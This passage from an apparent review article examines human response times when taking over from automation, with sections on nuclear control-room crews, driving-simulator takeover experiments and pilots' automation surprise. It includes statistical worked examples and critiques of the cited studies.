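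This works only if the relative spread of response times is the same for all actions that share a curve. To show how much the spread matters, the table gives the chance that the crew is late for two values of sigma, the spread of response times, assuming those times are lognormal.

| Time available ÷ median response time | Late, sigma 0.28 | Late, sigma 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 21% | 33% |
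| 1.5 | 7% | 21% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.004% | 1.4% |

The value of 0.28 comes from researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), who fitted several distributions to operator completion times published by EPRI. Xing and colleagues report that the lognormal fitted best. They warn that 0.28 applies to actions inside the control room and that the spread may be larger outside it. If so, a curve that is right for the control room would overestimate the chance of acting in time elsewhere in the plant. The value of 0.5 comes from the earlier worked example of the intervention effect.

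Errors in the median also matter. With 40 minutes available, a median response time of 20 minutes and a sigma of 0.28, the crew is late 0.7 per cent of the time. If the true median is 25 minutes, it is late almost 5 per cent of the time.

Another weakness of scaling is that part of the response time often does not depend on the crew. Suppose that operators need 5 minutes to start a cooldown and the plant then needs 15 minutes to cool. A crew that is half as fast takes 25 minutes instead of 20, only a quarter longer. If all 20 minutes were human work, the same crew would take 40. The two actions therefore need different curves, even though they have the same median time.

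Besides failing to respond, a crew can fail by acting promptly on a wrong diagnosis. A study that records only response times would count this as a success.

### Running out of time and making an error

IDHEAS-ECA, the method of Xing and colleagues, separates these two failures into Pt (running out of time) and Pc (making an error despite having enough time). To estimate Pc, the analyst considers 20 influences on performance, including training, task complexity and the reliability of the information. Time pressure is one of the 20, defined as the urgency people feel, which may not match the real deadline.

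Extra time cannot reduce the failure rate below Pc. If the crew with a median of 20 minutes and a sigma of 0.28 has a Pc of 1 per cent, it fails about 8 per cent of the time when 30 minutes are available, mostly because it acts too late. With 40 minutes, it fails 1.7 per cent of the time. With an hour, it still fails 1 per cent of the time, and a second hour would not reduce that.

Pt is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. Xing and colleagues treat both times as uncertain. The time required varies between crews, with most finishing near the median and a few taking much longer. The time available varies with conditions such as the size of a leak and the level in a tank when the leak began. The time required runs until the plant reaches the condition that counts as success, so it includes the cooling or depressurisation that follows the operator's last action.

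If both times are lognormal, with medians M_r (required) and M_a (available) and sigmas s_r and s_a, then

Pt = Φ(−ln(M_a / M_r) / √(s_r² + s_a²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In an example from Xing and colleagues, the crew needs a median of 20 minutes, and 95 per cent of crews finish within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The sigmas are then about 0.11 and 0.09. On the medians alone, the crew has a time margin of ten minutes. The distributions overlap slightly, however, and the overlap determines Pt. Xing and colleagues calculated it for several assumptions about the time available, while keeping its median and, except in the fixed case, its 95th percentile the same.

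| Assumed distribution of the time available | Pt |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
| Lognormal | 0.29% |
| Gamma | 0.29% |
| Normal | 0.59% |
| Weibull | 2.5% |

The highest value of Pt is about 190 times the lowest. A fixed deadline gives the lowest value because it excludes cases in which the plant deteriorates sooner than expected. Xing and colleagues warn that this underestimates Pt. The Weibull distribution gives the highest value because it allows for more unusually short windows. An analyst with only a few plant simulations usually cannot tell which distribution is correct. Xing and colleagues suggest starting with the lognormal and checking how much the result changes under the others.

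The crews in this example are unusually uniform. If their spread were the 0.28 that PNNL found, Pt would be 8.5 per cent instead of 0.3, with the same medians. With a Pc of 1 per cent, the overall probability of failure would rise from 1.3 to 9.4 per cent. The ten-minute margin is therefore of little use without the spread. PNNL's *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) also warns that single-value time estimates can hide the risk from differences among crews and plant conditions.

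The calculation assumes that the crew's speed and the plant's deadline are independent. In a real accident, a larger leak may drain the tank sooner and set off more alarms for the crew to sort through. If the slowest responses always coincided with the shortest windows, the 8.5 per cent would rise to 14 per cent.

Something similar happens when a crew has several things to do. Xing and colleagues note that a crew that is slow with one action leaves itself less time for the next. Suppose two actions each have a median of 20 minutes and a sigma of 0.28, and the crew has an hour for both. The crew would be late about 3 per cent of the time if its speeds on the two actions were unrelated, and 7 per cent if a slow crew were equally slow on both.

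Much of the method's input still comes from judgement. Analysts often lack timing data for an action, so they ask operators how long the fastest and slowest crews would take. The NRC has funded PNNL to collect experts' advice on making such estimates. According to Hunter, Pan and colleagues, the NRC is exploring a move from an older method, SPAR-H, to IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events and faulty equipment at plants.

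### Comparing predictions with real crews

*A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) used the simulator examinations that licensed operators take to requalify. The examination reports contained 4,071 critical tasks, of which operators failed 45, about 1 per cent. Examiners then applied ASEP, a procedure Swain published in 1987, to a random sample of 162 tasks and to all the failures. ASEP's predicted failure rate was on average about twice the observed rate. The small predictions were roughly right, but the large ones were much too high. The predictions did track difficulty, since Gore and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that they were unrelated to the true failure probabilities.

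This test covered individuals carrying out tasks after the diagnosis, so it supports ASEP's error estimates more than its time-reliability curve. The examination reports also contained little information about each plant's instruments and procedures, so the examiners had to supply the missing details from experience.

Two larger projects compared predictions with the performance of whole crews. The International HRA Empirical Study used a research simulator at Halden in Norway. According to *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (2018), 13 teams of analysts made predictions and 14 crews ran the scenarios. In one type of scenario, a steam generator tube ruptured, and in the other, the steam generators lost their feedwater supply. The teams predicted the probability of failure, the main influences on the crews and how the response would unfold. According to the NRC, the comparison covered nine actions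 in the tube ruptures and four in the losses of feedwater. *Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* emphasizes that earlier benchmarks had mostly compared methods with each other. Comparing predictions with crew performance was an important change because methods can agree and all be wrong.

The NRC then supported a second study, in a simulator in the United States, to address limitations of the first. Nine teams took part, and several methods had two teams each, which helps separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person using it. *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) compares teams that used the same method.

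Even these studies cannot check the small probabilities that risk assessments use. If all 14 crews succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Researchers would need about 3,000 crews to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure of an action that fails once in a thousand attempts. After the international study, Idaho National Laboratory concluded that nobody had satisfactorily demonstrated that the predicted error probabilities were accurate.

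It recommends Bayesian updating for small samples. An analyst starts with the method's estimate and adjusts it using simulator results. Suppose the method estimates a 1 per cent chance of failure, and the analyst gives that estimate as much weight as observations of 100 crews. If 14 crews are then tested and all succeed, the estimate falls only to 0.9 per cent, but if two of them fail, it rises to 2.6 per cent. A sample this small can show that an estimate is far too low, but it provides little confirmation of a good one.

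Response times are more informative than counts of failures because every crew provides a time, whether or not it succeeds. With a sigma of 0.28, 14 crews are enough to estimate the median to within about 15 per cent. They are far too few to show how slow the slowest one crew in a thousand would be, so any estimate of that time depends on the distribution the analyst assumes.

Most of these methods also date from when control rooms had fixed dials and switches. On digital screens, operators have to move between windows to find a reading or a control. This may take longer, but comparisons of digital and analogue systems have been inconclusive. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* lists the difference between them among the basic questions that simulator data could help answer. Until it is answered, analysts should be wary of applying the older response times to new control rooms.

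### From minutes to seconds

Comparing the time required with the time available works for any supervised machine, whether a driver has five seconds or a crew has half an hour, and in both cases the spread of response times matters as much as the median. The control-room numbers are much harder to apply elsewhere. A driver who has twice the median response time available is late more than ten times as often with a spread of 0.5 as with the control-room spread of 0.28, and only experiments with drivers can show which figure is closer to their actual spread.

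Uncertainty about the deadline also matters more when the deadline is short, since half a minute hardly affects a crew that has two hours. The NRC has applied IDHEAS-ECA to a confined-space scenario in which it treated the available time as a fixed 60 seconds. If people in such a scenario needed a median of 30 seconds, again with a sigma of 0.28, they would be late 0.7 per cent of the time with exactly 60 seconds available. They would be late almost 5 per cent of the time if the real window was most likely between 37 and 98 seconds.

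The probability of error is even harder to apply to other settings. The base error rates in IDHEAS-ECA come from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it, and Xing and colleagues caution against counting the benefit of these checks twice. Idaho National Laboratory describes the established methods as best suited to control-room work that closely follows written procedures, and says they have not been validated for the less scripted work of a severe accident. Control-room crews also train together on simulators. Someone alone in a self-steering car has no colleague to catch a mistake and no time to consult a procedure, so a Pc estimated for a control room is probably too low for that person.

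## Driving experiments: taking back control within a few seconds

Control-room crews seldom run out of time in tests. This happens more often in driving experiments, because nobody gets hurt in a simulator, and in some of these experiments a quarter of the participants crash.

In the standard experiment, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator while the automation steers, accelerates and brakes. The experimenters choose when the car meets something the automation cannot handle, such as a broken-down vehicle in its lane, and set the time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed. The car may issue a takeover request, a signal telling the driver to resume control, or it may give no signal and leave the driver to notice the problem. Researchers call it a silent failure when the system malfunctions without a signal. The experimenters record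 when the driver first steers or brakes, how sharply, and whether the car hits anything.

Whether drivers can count on a takeover request depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver must supervise the whole time and may get no request at all. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a request. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a closed track, using bends and stationary obstacles. Neither car issued a takeover request, although some runs included warnings.

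### How long drivers take

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on handing control back to the driver. It defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 per cent. This does not include the time needed to complete the manoeuvre. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 cases, Zhang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with study means from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

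Part of this variation comes from the situation. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers took 2.58 seconds on average to take back control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic, presumably because they had more to take in before they could act. A phone conversation made much less difference. Some of the variation also comes from the signal. Yoon and colleagues found that people watching a video took 2.42 seconds after a visual-only request, but 1.88 seconds when a vibration came with it.

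Drivers also vary within a single situation, and they seem to vary more than control-room crews, for whom researchers estimated a sigma of 0.28. Liang and colleagues list the mean and standard deviation of takeover times for 28 experimental conditions. If the times are lognormal, the sigmas range from 0.26 to 0.56, with a median of about 0.42, and only one is below 0.28. Each sigma covers one group of people in one situation, so the spread is probably larger on real roads, where different drivers and situations mix.

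The distributions of takeover times are skewed, with a long tail of slow responses that determines how many drivers are late. Suppose a car travels at 120 km/h towards a blocked lane and brakes as hard as the car in the earlier five-second example. It needs 69 m to stop, so the point of no return comes 2.1 seconds before the time budget runs out. The table shows how many drivers would brake too late to avoid a collision if the mean takeover time were always 2.72 seconds.

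| Time budget | Latest moment to brake | Too late, sigma 0.28 | Too late, sigma 0.42 | Too late, sigma 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.9 s | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| 7 s | 4.9 s | 1.2% | 5% | 9% |
| 10 s | 7.9 s | 0.004% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

A driver who takes the mean time to respond avoids the collision in every row of the table. But a third of drivers respond too late when they have 5 seconds, and when they have 7 seconds, the proportion who are too late varies more than sevenfold depending on the spread of response times. The calculation overstates the danger because some drivers could steer round the obstacle and because people respond faster when time is short.

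### Less time, faster and rougher responses

Six experiments from the review show the effect of the time budget on takeover time. They are by Gold and colleagues (2013), Clark and Feng (2017), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Huang and Pitts (2022), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024). The table compares the shortest and longest budgets in each experiment.

| Experiment | Time budgets | Mean takeover times | Extra time available | Extra time used before acting |
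|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5 s, 7 s | 2.10 s, 2.89 s | 2 s | 0.79 s |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5 s, 7.5 s | 2.07 s, 1.91 s | 3 s | −0.16 s |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4 s, 8 s | 2.28 s, 2.80 s | 4 s | 0.52 s |
| Huang and Pitts | 4 s, 7 s | 1.75 s, 1.79 s | 3 s | 0.04 s |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5 s, 10 s | 2.05 s, 2.60 s | 5 s | 0.55 s |
| Wu and colleagues | 3 s, 15 s | 2.07 s, 3.08 s | 12 s | 1.01 s |

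In four of the six experiments, drivers with more time waited noticeably longer before acting, but they kept most of the extra time for the manoeuvre. In Gold's experiment, drivers with 5 seconds acted 0.8 seconds sooner than drivers with 7, which made up for only part of the 2-second difference and left them 1.2 seconds less for the manoeuvre.

Hurried drivers also handle the car worse. Liang and colleagues cite work by Gold and colleagues from 2013 and 2018 linking short time budgets to overreactions and poor takeovers, and Zhang and colleagues also found better performance with longer budgets in their meta-analysis. The earlier worked example of the intervention effect is too optimistic for drivers because it assumed that a shortage of time made operators late but no less accurate. Even drivers who act in time may brake or swerve too hard.

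Experimenters do not agree on what counts as a good takeover. Gold and colleagues treated a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover. Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve it by braking abruptly. Abrupt braking keeps the car away from the obstacle but may be uncomfortable and may endanger people in vehicles behind.

### Whether drivers can have too much time

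Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget increases. They expect outcomes to be poor when the budget is much shorter than the time a driver needs, to improve up to a peak as the budget grows, and then to decline slowly. They based this curve on their reading of the literature and did not fit it to data. To measure it, they recommend simulator experiments with budgets ranging from very short to excessively long.

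The rising part of the curve is well supported, but the decline depends on which outcomes are counted. Liang and colleagues combine safety with comfort and efficiency, and say that safety stays high after the peak while the other two suffer. Safety could plausibly suffer too, since Huang and Pitts suggested that drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Yet older drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred a 45-second time budget to a 15-second one.

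The experiments also provide little evidence of where the peak lies, because most did not test long enough budgets to find it. Of eleven experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, eight led to a recommendation for the longest budget tested or an even longer one. Finding that 7 seconds is better than 4 does not show that 7 is enough. Wan and Wu are an exception, having tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds. They considered 10 seconds acceptable and found that very long budgets added little further safety.

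If drivers differ this much, a single time budget will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) therefore want the car to predict how long the driver will take and add a "takeover buffer", the time left once the driver has taken over. They looked for the right buffer in a simulator, where 57 participants each took over nine times from an automated car travelling at 100 km/h, always with 7 seconds between the request and the obstacle. Participants did a memory task before each request, and traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre.

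No driver crashed, but drivers braked harder and came closer to the obstacle in dense traffic, even though they had the same amount of time. They performed best, and felt safest, when 5 or 6 seconds remained after they had taken over. The experimenters gave everybody 7 seconds, so the drivers with 5 or 6 left were those who had responded within 1 or 2. These drivers may have been more alert or more skilled, or had an easier situation. The result therefore does not show that a driver who needs 4 seconds to respond would do equally well if given 10.

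Drivers generally wanted a time budget of more than 7 seconds. Those who took 2 seconds to respond preferred about 8 seconds, and those who took 5 preferred about 10. Liang and colleagues turned these preferences into a rule that adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of up to 3 seconds, and 5.30 seconds to longer ones. The rule came 13 per cent closer to drivers' preferences than a fixed 7 seconds, but it was tested on the same drivers whose preferences had set the margins. A fixed budget of 8 or 9 seconds would have been a fairer comparison. The rule also gives some slower drivers less time than faster ones, since a driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds and one with 3.1 gets only 8.4.

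No participant has yet driven with an adaptive time budget. A car can offer one only if it detects early enough that it will need help. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds to take over, so at 100 km/h the car must detect the problem about 280 m ahead, unless it slows down in the meantime. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not meant for sudden events, such as another car cutting in.

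### Watching the hazard and hitting it

More time does not help drivers who see the danger but do not realise that they have to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) showed this on a test track near Gothenburg. In two of its experiments, 76 people each spent 30 minutes supervising a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h. The supposed automation, which worked almost perfectly, was actually a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits, including with objects in the lane, and that they had to intervene when necessary. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

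After half an hour, the car in front swerved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary balloon car or a rubbish bag, about 60 m and 3 seconds ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. Twenty-one participants (28 per cent) drove into the object while looking at it.

The object had first come into view at the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before the drivers reached it, and then disappeared behind the car in front. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) used the video recordings to time each step of the drivers' response. They compared 46 people who afterwards reported high trust that the automation would handle the obstacle with 26 who reported low trust. Both groups first looked surprised about 7.5 seconds before the object, but the typical low-trust driver steered with 1.9 seconds left and the typical high-trust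 driver with 1.1. With the braking force assumed above, a car at 70 km/h has to start braking at least 1.2 seconds before the object to stop in time, so by then the typical high-trust driver could avoid it only by steering.

All 21 people who crashed were in the high-trust group. None braked, and about half never steered. Nearly all said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act. They lost their time between noticing the object and deciding to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that people who expect the car to brake don't notice anything wrong until the obstacle looks larger, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

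Holding the wheel made no difference. Nine of the 30 people who had to keep their hands on it crashed, as did 12 of the 46 others. The crash rate was also practically the same with the balloon car (8 of 30) as with the rubbish bag (13 of 46), so the crashes probably didn't happen because some participants saw no harm in running over a bag.

Participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle may explain it by saying they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe trust as associated with crashing and do not claim that it was the cause. Earlier attention also mattered. About 70 per cent of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the preceding half hour, and looking at it in the last few seconds was not enough to make up for that.

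Drivers who do not expect the car to help are also slow to respond. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, told 48 people that the automation in their simulator could not detect or respond to any hazard. On a city street with traffic moving at 30 mph, the participants encountered pedestrians stepping into the road and an oncoming car turning across their path. They looked at these hazards equally early whether or not the automation was driving, but responded 0.6 to 1.1 seconds later when it was. A car at 30 mph travels about 13 m in a second. Because the participants had been warned, misplaced trust is unlikely to explain the whole delay. People who are already steering and using the pedals may find it easier to slow down as a precaution, and the manual drivers often responded before a pedestrian had stepped out.

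### Corrections drivers have not practised

In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) exposed 32 drivers in a simulator to two faults of Level 2 cars. They wanted to give courts a realistic idea of how fast a driver can correct the automation.

The first fault was a steering limit. United Nations rules cap the sideways acceleration that such systems may use at 3 m/s², which is enough for a bend with a radius of 190 m only up to about 86 km/h. The simulated car ran wide and crossed into the oncoming lane, as a Volkswagen and a Tesla had done in the researchers' earlier road tests. All 31 drivers who were using the automation left their lane; the remaining driver had been steering manually all along. The design made this almost inevitable, because the warning came only after the car had crossed the centre line.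 Before then, an attentive driver could at best have judged from the car's path that it would run wide.

Drivers in the experiment took 0.37 seconds on average to start moving their hands. Because 29 of the 31 had let go of the wheel, they took another 0.44 seconds to bring their hands to it and start steering. Reaching the full steering angle took 0.65 seconds more. They spent 1.9 seconds in the oncoming lane, and another car was 2.75 seconds away when they crossed the line.

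Paula and colleagues estimate a total steering reaction time of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for manual driving, and want cars to warn drivers at least 1.74 seconds ahead. They got their range by adding confidence intervals, which show uncertainty about the average driver, not differences between drivers. If the three parts of the reaction vary independently and roughly normally, about a quarter of drivers in this experiment needed more than 1.74 seconds, so a court that used this limit would find many ordinary drivers too slow.

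The second fault was phantom braking, in which the emergency brake engages needlessly. The system misclassified a car ahead that had moved into a turning lane as an obstacle, and braked while a truck was following behind. Drivers could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Seven of the 32 drivers did this before the car stopped. Nine did nothing, nine put a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and seven pressed the brake.

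Drivers may have failed to override the braking because pressing the accelerator during a collision warning goes against what they have practised. Lack of time does not explain the failures well, since a car braking at 5 m/s², the rate in the experiment, takes more than 5 seconds to stop from 100 km/h. Ignorance does not explain them either, at least for the 16 participants who had read beforehand how to override the system, because they did no better than the others. Even the seven who succeeded took 1.1 seconds on average to move a foot to the accelerator and press it, when moving to the brake normally takes 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. One driver went back and forth between the pedals.

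If emergency braking is usually warranted, a driver who accelerates whenever it engages will cause more collisions than they prevent. The 25 drivers who did not override the brake may have followed a sensible rule that failed in this case, although they could have seen that the lane ahead was clear. Engineers would do better to reduce the harm from phantom braking by making it rarer than by relying on drivers to cancel it.

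### Crashes and the time available

Researchers report takeover times more consistently than crash rates. Liang and colleagues report in their review that Wan and Wu found fewer crashes with longer time budgets, as did Yin and Pan. The evidence on intermediate budgets is less clear. In a 2021 experiment, Liang and colleagues gave drivers margins of 3, 4, 5 or 6 seconds after they had taken over. Their review lists 4 seconds as the shortest margin that kept collisions below a preset rate, but in their paper on the experiment they report that all takeovers succeeded and that drivers preferred 4 seconds.

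*Were they in the loop during automated driving?* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2017) reports how often drivers crashed in a University of Leeds simulator when they had only a few seconds to take over. Seventy-five people supervised an automated car on a motorway. For some of them, the experimenters hid the road behind artificial fog or added a quiz or memory task. Then any fog cleared and a flashing symbol signalled that the automation was uncertain. Three seconds later the car in front braked hard, leaving 3 seconds until a collision. This happened twice in a drive of about 20 minutes, with harmless events before and in between.

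| Experiment | Time available | Signal to the driver | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victor and colleagues | 3 s after the obstacle reappeared | None | 21 of 76 drivers (28%) |
| Louw and colleagues, first emergency | 3 s after the car in front braked | Alert 3 s earlier | 19 of 75 drivers (25%) |
| Louw and colleagues, second emergency | 3 s after the car in front braked | Alert 3 s earlier | 4 of 75 drivers (5%) |
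| Liang and colleagues (own experiment) | 7 s | Takeover request | None in 9 takeovers by each of 57 drivers |

Crashes were common when drivers had 3 seconds to take back control and absent when they had 7, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the signal and how often drivers had practised. The absence of crashes at 7 seconds is also consistent with a true crash rate as high as about 0.6 per cent, or higher given that the same people drove repeatedly.

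In Leeds, the crash rate fell by four fifths between the first emergency and the second, which is more striking because the drivers and the time available were the same. Those who crashed the first time had looked at the centre of the road less than the others in the first two seconds after the alert, and then stared at it. By the second emergency, participants knew that the car in front might brake and that their own would not. The average crash rate across the two emergencies, 15 per cent, is therefore too low for surprised drivers and too high for prepared ones.

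### Danger, rarity and long exposure

On the road, drivers face nearly every emergency for the first time. Most experiments do not reproduce this, because recruiting a new participant for each observation is expensive. In the study by Liang and colleagues, each participant received nine takeover requests, each 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had engaged. In the study by Lee and colleagues, participants met a real or potential hazard about once a minute. Expecting an event makes a large difference to reaction time even in manual driving. Paula and colleagues report that the German Federal Highway Research Institute analysed 160 sources and put braking reactions at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for those who do not.

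Drivers may also behave differently after months of use. Participants in the phantom-braking study had driven less than 9 km before the first emergency, and nearly all of those using the automation had already taken their hands off the wheel when the car ran wide. Paula and colleagues cite a long-term study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which drivers let go of the wheel more often as they got used to the system. A half-hour experiment probably understates how much people come to rely on a car that has never failed.

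The absence of danger could bias the results in either direction, because people may try less hard but may also stay calmer. On a test track, participants know that the researchers are unlikely to let them get hurt, which could make them slower to intervene. Pipkorn and colleagues concede that their track lacked realism and see hardly any ethical way to make it more realistic.

The review's only large comparison with real roads suggests that drivers take over faster there. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the research literature. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so those with shorter times must have supplied most of the cases. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch for mistakes, and many of the takeovers may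 have been easy. The records show how fast a prepared person can respond in a real car, but an owner who has learned to trust the automation over a year of commuting could be much slower.

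## Pilots and automation surprise: surveys, simulator studies and accident reports

Airline pilots have advantages over the drivers in these experiments. They practise emergencies, fly with a colleague who can catch their mistakes, and are usually high enough to have more time to respond. Even so, their automation sometimes does something they did not expect, or fails to do something they expected. Human-factors researchers call this automation surprise.

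### What is it doing, and why?

A modern autopilot has many modes, such as holding an altitude, following a stored route or climbing away from an abandoned landing. The same movement of the controls can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion means believing that the autopilot is in one mode when it is in another.

In 1989 Earl Wiener published a list of questions that pilots asked about their automation. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, extended it with remarks from their own studies. Pilots asked what the automation was doing, why, what it would do next and how it had got into its current mode, and some asked only how to stop it. Sarter and Woods had called these situations automation surprises in a 1997 handbook chapter with Charles Billings. They considered surprises most likely when the automation acts without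 an immediate instruction and gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next, and the pilots have gaps in their knowledge of how it works.

Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked pilots' eye movements in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and reported in 2007 that the pilots frequently failed to notice automatic mode changes, even though the cockpit displays show the current mode. According to Woods and Sarter, crews mostly discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they have lost some of the time they had to respond. An aircraft descending at 2,000 feet per minute drops more than 300 feet while its crew spends ten seconds working out what is happening.

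Woods and Sarter add that managing the automation takes the most work when pilots have the least time to spare, because an unusual or fast-moving situation requires more monitoring and more communication, including with the machine. Bainbridge had made a similar point about plant operators.

### A captain and an autopilot working against each other

On 11 February 1991, an Interflug Airbus A310 with 109 people on board was approaching Moscow on autopilot when the controller told the crew to abandon the landing because the runway was not clear. The pilots selected go-around mode, and the autopilot began a standard climb. About 40 seconds later, the captain thought the nose was too high and pushed the control column forward, believing this would disconnect the autopilot.

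In go-around mode, however, the autopilot stayed on and countered the pilot's push by adjusting the stabiliser, the movable tailplane, to raise the nose. The longer he pushed, the more nose-up trim built up. When the aircraft reached the selected altitude, the autopilot disconnected, but the pilots did not notice. The stabiliser was now set for a steep climb and the engines were at take-off thrust. The aircraft climbed almost vertically to 5,580 feet, stalled and dived to below 1,500 feet. It stalled four times in about six minutes before the pilots reduced thrust and regained control, and nobody was hurt.

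German investigators found no technical fault. They concluded that the crew had not understood the autopilot's logic and had missed the warnings. The captain had flown the A310 for only 730 hours, after more than 5,600 on an older Soviet turboprop.

The captain reacted promptly to something he disliked, but his intervention made the outcome much worse. The autopilot would probably have completed the climb and levelled off if he had left the column alone. More time would not have helped him while he misunderstood the mode, because more trim would have built up.

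### How often automation surprises pilots

Accident files cannot show how often automation surprises pass without harm, so De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots for *Automation surprise*. They recruited the pilots through the pilots' association, websites and pre-flight briefings. Just over half were captains, and the median pilot had 7,500 flying hours. The researchers asked the pilots to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?"

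Each pilot had about three surprises a year, or roughly one in 110 flights, based on the median of 28 flights a month. About 90 per cent of the surprises did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. The researchers estimate that each pilot has a surprise serious enough to report about once every three years, so an airline with 3,000 pilots could expect about a thousand reports a year.

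These figures rely on pilots' memories, and they exclude surprises that nobody noticed and those that nobody survived. They also don't show how long the automation had been doing the wrong thing before the pilot noticed, or how much time was left to correct it. But they show that pilots usually recover, which fits Woods and Sarter's view that breakdowns between crew and automation are fairly common but become accidents only when other things go wrong too.

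### Too much trust or the wrong picture

In *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), De Boer and Dekker used the same answers to compare two explanations. One of them, Parasuraman and Manzey's complacency model, holds that people who work with reliable automation come to trust it too much and check it less. In this model, they become more careless the longer nothing contradicts their trust, until a failure surprises them.

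In Rankin, Woltjer and Field's sensemaking model, pilots interpret new information to fit the picture they already have of the situation and may overlook whatever does not fit. When the mismatch becomes too large, they are surprised and have to form a new picture before they can act sensibly. On this account, even a conscientious pilot who watches the instruments can be surprised.

| | Complacency model | Sensemaking model | Pilots' answers |
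|---|---|---|---|
| Trust after a surprise | May fall considerably | Need not fall | Unchanged for 59%, clearly lower for 9% |
| Who discovers the problem | Often an alarm or a colleague | Often the pilot | The pilot 89%, an alarm 7%, a colleague 5% |
| Main cause | Too much trust, poor awareness of the situation | Poor knowledge of the automation in that situation | Malfunction 63%, wrong input 24%, lack of system knowledge 19% |

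De Boer and Dekker have weaker evidence than they suggest for their conclusion that the sensemaking model fits better on every point. Their significance tests show only that pilots did not spread their answers evenly across the categories, which would be true of most survey questions. In the complacency model, one failure may reduce trust, so the model is also consistent with many pilots' trust staying the same. Pilots asked when they last exclaimed at the automation will tend to recall surprises they noticed themselves.

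The causes are also open to interpretation. Some pilots reported malfunctions, which De Boer and Dekker count as misunderstandings because aircraft systems are so reliable. They may be right, but the pilots did not describe them that way. Thirty-eight pilots mentioned too much trust or complacency. The paper gives this as 12 per cent, which seems to be a share of all 315 reasons given. It is 21 per cent of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, about the same as the figure for lack of system knowledge, if that figure is a share of pilots.

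Both explanations could be true, since complacency delays noticing a problem and a wrong mental model delays understanding it. A better alarm would help a complacent pilot, but pilots with the wrong mental model may ignore it, as the Interflug crew did. The drivers near Gothenburg who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to brake had a similar problem.

### The same stall, expected and unexpected

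In an aerodynamic stall, the wing loses lift because its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. Pilots learn to recover by lowering the nose. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 airline pilots through the same stall twice in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. Half the pilots had the unexpected stall first.

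Before the test, every pilot had a briefing on the recovery procedure and practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls. The researchers told the pilots that the expected stall would come as they crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they pretended to start a new part of the study on illusions of movement. They asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, and started the stall while he was looking at the scale. In both cases, a sudden tailwind cut airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

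| | Expected | Surprising |
|---|---|---|
| Mean response time | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Controlled the load on the wings adequately | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Mean height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

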